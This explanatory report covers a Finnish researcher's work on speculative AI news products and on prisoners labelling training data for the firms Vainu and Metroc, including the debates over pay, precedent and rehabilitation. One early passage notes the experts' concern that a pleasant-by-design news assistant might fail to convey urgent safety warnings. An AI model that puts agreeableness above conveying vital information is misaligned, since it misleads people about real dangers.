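- *NewsLens* alters articles to match the reader's political and religious views.
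- *Together* is a television news programme whose artificial presenter adapts to whoever is watching.
- *Forms* converts articles into podcasts and other formats, and can imitate famous people commenting on them.

Eight experts discussed the fictions in two four-hour workshops. Lehtiniemi was one of four from outside the design team, who answered written questions about the fictions beforehand.

The experts thought that such products might reach people who avoid the news, and that added context could help readers understand complicated events, but they considered the risks greater. An assistant like *Zenith*, which is usually meant to be pleasant, would have to recognise that people need to close their windows after an accident at a power plant. Personalised news could also leave people without a shared understanding of events. The participant whose initial and field match Lehtiniemi's questioned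 whether users of *Discover* would really be rational truth-seekers, and asked why the app should not offer gossip about politicians instead. Lehtiniemi had raised a similar doubt about markets in personal data.

Design fictions are good for exposing assumptions like this one before anyone has built the product, but they cannot show how likely a harm is or what ordinary readers would do. The eight experts were all Finnish, most of them knew one another, and all co-wrote the paper, so they helped to interpret evidence they had supplied themselves. Four had also helped to develop the fictions they were judging. One workshop question was why the imagined solutions might be inappropriate or inadequate, and the team chose to focus its analysis on doubtful assumptions and risks. The finding that the risks outweighed the benefits is therefore weak evidence that they actually do.

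Some of the doubts about accuracy may also be out of date. Kiskola and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which GPT-4 checked facts less well than human fact-checkers, and much newer models have since replaced it. But even an assistant that made no mistakes could show each person different news, so the concern about a shared understanding of events would remain.

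## Fieldwork on prisoners who label data for AI

Many AI systems learn from examples that people prepare by hand, for instance by marking which words in an article are company names. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein have studied this work, called data labour, in Finland's closed prisons, which hold repeat offenders and people convicted of especially serious crimes. Two companies have bought data labour there, Vainu from 2019 and Metroc from 2022.

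### Vainu in the Helsinki and Turku prisons

Vainu is a Helsinki start-up that sells information about companies to other firms' sales teams. Its software collects facts from financial statements, business news, social media and websites. *Prisoners training AI* (Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein 2022), a chapter of the book *Everyday Automation*, explains that when the software cannot classify a text, it automatically sends the text out for labelling, usually to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

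That did not work for Finnish texts. Finnish speakers have little reason to join the marketplace, because social benefits make such low pay unattractive. Vainu had used interns and considered agency staff, but it wanted many workers who were constantly available. Translating the texts into English introduced too many errors. Language models have since become much better at Finnish, so a company with the same problem today might depend less on Finnish readers.

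Tuomas Rasila, one of Vainu's founders, thought of having prisoners label data because they have plenty of time. The scheme ran for 15 months from March 2019 in two closed prisons, and a few dozen prisoners took part. *Prisoners Involved in the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Rahkila, 2019) describes how a prisoner logged in with a code from the staff, read a text and answered a simple question, such as whether the article was about a company acquisition. In another task, the prisoner coloured organisations green, places yellow, people red and job titles violet, which required some thought about context. Helsinki is usually a place, but in a sentence about the city hiring 1,000 summer workers it is an employer and should be green.

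Several prisoners answered the same question, which made the labels more reliable. Vainu could see each completed task but not who had done it. The laptops ran only Vainu's application, connected only to approved addresses and kept no data after shutdown. Even so, one prison counsellor told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that people might assume a prisoner with a computer would use it to buy drugs on the dark web.

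Vainu found the labels better than those it usually got from Mechanical Turk, and both sides planned to expand the project. In the summer of 2020, a new management team at Vainu ended it because it was not part of the company's core business. Prison officials tried to change the managers' minds, and even cited Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein's research proposal as a sign of the project's value.

### What the company and the prisons hoped for

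In their paper for Kaun and colleagues' 2020 conference panel, Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein start from the idea that data have become a cheap resource. They argue that this happens only when somebody also organises cheap human labour to make the data usable. For Vainu, prisons were a source of such labour that no competitor had used.

Companies had moved much of the prisons' simple work to countries with lower wages, so prison officials welcomed a new customer. Labelling also suited prisoners who could not join a workshop. The prison service first offered it to women in a mostly male prison, and also considered it suitable for young prisoners and for people held apart from the others, such as sex offenders. Officials thought that reading and interpreting texts was more demanding than packing screws, and that it might help people who saw themselves as bad learners.

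Much of the hope rested on prisoners getting to use a computer. Finnish law requires life in prison to resemble life outside as closely as possible, a rule known as the normality principle, yet prisoners in closed wards had little or no access to computers. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein compare the scheme to what the media scholar Brooke Erin Duffy calls aspirational labour, work that people do now because they expect it to benefit them later. Duffy studied women who made online content in the hope of a career. In the prisons, it was mainly officials and Rasila who had hopes, on the prisoners' behalf, and nobody expected a career in labelling. The officials wanted to help prisoners with very poor prospects manage a little better in a digital society.

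There is little evidence that this happened. A counsellor described women working in silent concentration and asking one another for help. The researchers also heard more than once about a woman from a marginal ethnic minority who had never used a computer, came to enjoy the news items and liked being able to say that she had helped to create AI. Both accounts come from people who wanted the scheme to succeed. The 2020 conference paper lists observations of prisoners at work among its sources, but the chapter relies on documents and on interviews with company representatives and prison officials. COVID-19 closed the prisons to visitors just after the researchers had obtained permission to observe and interview inside. The chapter therefore describes the organisers' aims well but includes almost nothing from the prisoners.

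Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein also compare the prisons with global labour platforms. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call the hidden human work behind automated services "ghost work", because the customer sees the worker only as an identification number. On Mechanical Turk, software matches tasks to workers. In the prisons, staff chose who would do the work, considered whether the texts were suitable and watched how people coped. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein conclude that the prisoners were real people to those in charge of them, and that calling the work simple exploitation would overlook this.

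The contrast holds for the prison staff but not for the customer, Vainu, which did not know who did its work and deliberately took no interest. Vainu also paid the prison service by the task, at roughly the market rate, which was extremely low by Finnish standards. In late 2020 it offered workers on Mechanical Turk 36 US cents to label a business article. The prisoners received only a daily allowance set by law, not the task payments.

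### The Metroc pilot

In April 2022 the prison service signed a one-year agreement with Metroc, which collects, sorts and sells public information about construction projects. Its founder, Jussi Virnala, had once been a summer trainee at the Ministry of Justice and had phoned a contact at the prison service with the idea. According to the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*, the pilot had 12 workstations in prisons at Hämeenlinna, Helsinki, Sukeva and Turku.

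Min (2024), in *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers*, describes a typical shift. Three prisoners who have taken a short course on construction and AI sit in a room for three hours, with a break. Each reads texts on a laptop and answers questions about them, such as whether a document contains an approved building permit or names the contractor.

If a town's minutes show that it approved a permit for a new school but postponed choosing a builder, the prisoner answers yes to the question about the permit and no to the one about the builder. The software learns from many such answers to find the same kinds of facts in unlabelled documents. Metroc can then tell a window manufacturer that the school is going ahead but has no builder yet.

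Prisoners earn €4.62 a day for labelling data. For a three-hour shift, that is €1.54 an hour, the rate given in McMaster University's *Long hours and low wages*. The prison service says the allowance is the same as for other prison work. However, the law sets two levels, and in the Vainu scheme labelling earned the higher one, slightly more than packing. One prisoner, who used the name Robin, told Min that the pay was €3 a day at first and €4.62 later.

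Puolakka wrote in *Smart Prison* (2022) that the work was meant for prisoners who could not do physical work or work among others. Eleven women at Hämeenlinna had taken part by 2023, and some participants had gone on to a basic online course about AI. Metroc's developers met the prison supervisors every month to adjust the tasks.

Min's report of September 2024 is the latest dated account that describes the work as ongoing, so the original agreement must have been extended. It is unclear whether prisoners still label texts for Metroc in late 2026.

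### The REPAIR project

The REPAIR researchers took on the prison research as a case study. They assume that people notice the arrangements behind algorithmic systems mainly when something fails, and they count both technical faults and losses of trust as breakages. By that definition, Vainu's withdrawal was a breakage. The software worked, but the partnership depended on a few managers who could be replaced.

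The Strategic Research Council, which operates within the Research Council of Finland, approved the funding in September 2022. It gave the leading group in Helsinki about €965,000, according to the Research Council of Finland, and other groups received separate grants. Demos Helsinki coordinates the consortium's work with companies and other outside partners. The University of Helsinki dates the first phase from October 2022 to September 2025. A further phase runs from October 2025 to September 2028.

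Lehtiniemi probably takes part in the current phase. In their December 2025 editorial, he and Tarkkala name a REPAIR grant whose number does not match any of the first-phase grants. The university's public record of the new phase covers only the share of another researcher, Pekka Mäkelä, so it does not show whether Lehtiniemi is involved.

The researchers planned to do much more in the prisons than the pandemic had allowed. In 2023 the Prison and Probation Service of Finland announced in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence* that they would follow the cooperation with Metroc, interview the staff who supervised the work, watch the labelling and talk with the prisoners. They wanted to find out how each party benefited and what prison work requires in a digital age. In the same press release, Ruckenstein said that the needs of the public and private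 sectors met in "a functional and exceptional way". This was a favourable judgement to publish at the start of a study, especially through the organisation she was about to study.

Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein do not appear to have published a full account of this fieldwork. In *Friction in data labour*, a conference talk given in June, Ruckenstein (2022) used the anthropologist Anna Tsing's idea of friction to examine the contradictory aims of the people involved, but the talk came before the announced study. The main sources for Lehtiniemi's later views on the scheme are therefore a blog post and interviews with journalists.

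### Lehtiniemi's defence and its critics

In 2023 the technology magazine WIRED interviewed Lehtiniemi for a story about the Metroc pilot. He thought the story described the elements of the project well but left readers feeling that something must be about to go wrong. In his blog post, he calls this the threat narrative. He argues that people who assume AI can only do harm also assume that regulation achieves nothing, and that they miss cases that could show how to do better. He is most interested in the fact that a technology company cannot reshape the Finnish prison, because the prison already has its own rules and values and the company must work within them.

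A Human Rights Watch researcher told WIRED that the texts in Finland might be harmless but that the precedent was worrying. Once companies saw prisoners as an untapped workforce, the researcher said, they might send them traumatic material to label, as had happened to people in Kenya who helped train ChatGPT. Lehtiniemi answers that rules already prevent companies from making prisoners handle toxic substances with their bare hands or submit to harmful medical experiments. He expects the same rules to keep out disturbing content, though he wants people to keep monitoring AI projects in prisons closely.

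This is a good answer for Finland as long as officials apply the rules carefully, but he does not identify a specific rule about disturbing content. He and Ruckenstein had noted in their chapter that the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee criticised Finnish prisons for primitive cells and for the conditions of segregated prisoners. Humane laws had not prevented those conditions, and segregated prisoners are among the people for whom officials thought labelling most suitable. The answer also only partly addresses the fear of a precedent. Finnish authorities told Min that other European countries had consulted them about the AI work and the country's digital prisons, and other countries might adopt the work without Finland's protections.

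Critics also object to the pay. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, accepted that the texts were not traumatising but took Metroc's use of prisoners as a sign that the work was badly paid and potentially exploitative. Pia Puolakka, who managed the prison service's digital programme, replied to such concerns that prisoners do not pay for food or housing, so comparing their work with the open labour market is misleading. This is a fair point about living costs, but it does not show that Metroc pays a fair price for the labels. Judging that would require knowing how much the company pays the prison service.

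Lehtiniemi told Min that the prisons have prisoners label data for rehabilitation, and that Finnish companies that need a lot of data would have to look elsewhere. Finland has only about 3,000 prisoners, so the scheme cannot grow very large, and Metroc's own staff also label texts. He sees the small number of prisoners as part of the protection against abuse. In their earlier chapter, he and Ruckenstein had been more open to growth, writing that with suitable partners the Vainu pilot could have become a general platform for data labour.

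Oğuz Alyanak, an anthropologist with the Fairwork project at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubts the many companies that advertise data work as a way to gain skills for later jobs. He told Min that most workers do it because they have few other choices. He was speaking about the industry and declined to judge the Finnish case. Lehtiniemi makes a more modest claim for the prison work. He thinks it has some value because it lets prisoners use a computer, and prisons have few computers.

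Robin's answers give both men some support. Robin did the work to pass the time and earn money, found it boring and preferred physical jobs, but also learned what AI is and gained some rhythm in everyday life. Satu Rahkila, a prison official, said most prisoners who tried the work wanted to continue, which could mean that they valued it or that the alternatives were worse.

Alyanak also warned that a strictly regulated workplace can keep problems out of public view. This is the hardest criticism for Lehtiniemi to answer, because he relies on the same regulation to protect the prisoners. When Min interviewed Robin, the prison service passed on the questions and sent back translated answers, so a prisoner with a serious complaint would have had to make it through the organisation that ran the scheme. Independent interviews with prisoners, which the researchers announced in 2023, would be the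 best reply, so their findings matter more than Lehtiniemi's statements to the press.

Prison rules could stop Vainu from giving prisoners harmful work, but they could not make the company stay after officials had trained supervisors in more prisons. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein criticised this sharply in their chapter, writing that companies readily start projects with public support and then leave without having to account for it.

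### Digital skills and life after release

No published study has followed the labellers after their release, so nobody knows whether the work helped them find a job or avoid new crimes. The most relevant research is on digital services in prison more generally. Järveläinen and Rantanen (2026), in *Digital Inclusion in Finnish Smart Prison*, interviewed 12 women in a closed prison where every cell has a laptop for approved online services, study materials and contact with staff. The laptops increased interaction between staff and prisoners, but some women lacked the skills or motivation to benefit, and website restrictions left staff to decide who could use what. Finland has three such prisons and has stopped adding more for lack of money.

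*Incarcerated People's Limitations of Digital Agency and Re-entry into Digitalised Society* (2026), by the same researchers, draws on all 37 interviews from the fieldwork, including those with staff. It concludes that digital services can support a return to society, especially alongside humane personal contact, but that the women did not have enough skills, access or chances to use the services independently. A prisoner could practise reading and concentration on Vainu's labelling laptops and become less afraid of computers, but could not learn to apply for housing or benefits online, because the laptops ran a single application. Labelling may therefore help with the first step towards using digital services, but prisoners would need other programmes for most of the rest.

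Measuring any effect on reoffending would be difficult even with good records. Järveläinen and Rantanen report a recidivism rate of 45% for women in Finnish prisons in 2023. At that rate, about five of the 11 women who labelled texts at Hämeenlinna would reoffend, and if only three did, the difference could easily be luck. The women who choose a computer job may also differ from those who refuse it.

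Long interviews could still show what the work meant to people later. For *Employment paths after release from prison*, researchers interviewed 22 people before and after they left Finnish open prisons, where conditions are less restrictive. Some became part of working life, some stayed outside it, and others remained somewhere in between. Similar interviews with former labellers could show whether they ever used what they had learned, or whether the work had only been a quieter way to earn €4.62 a day.
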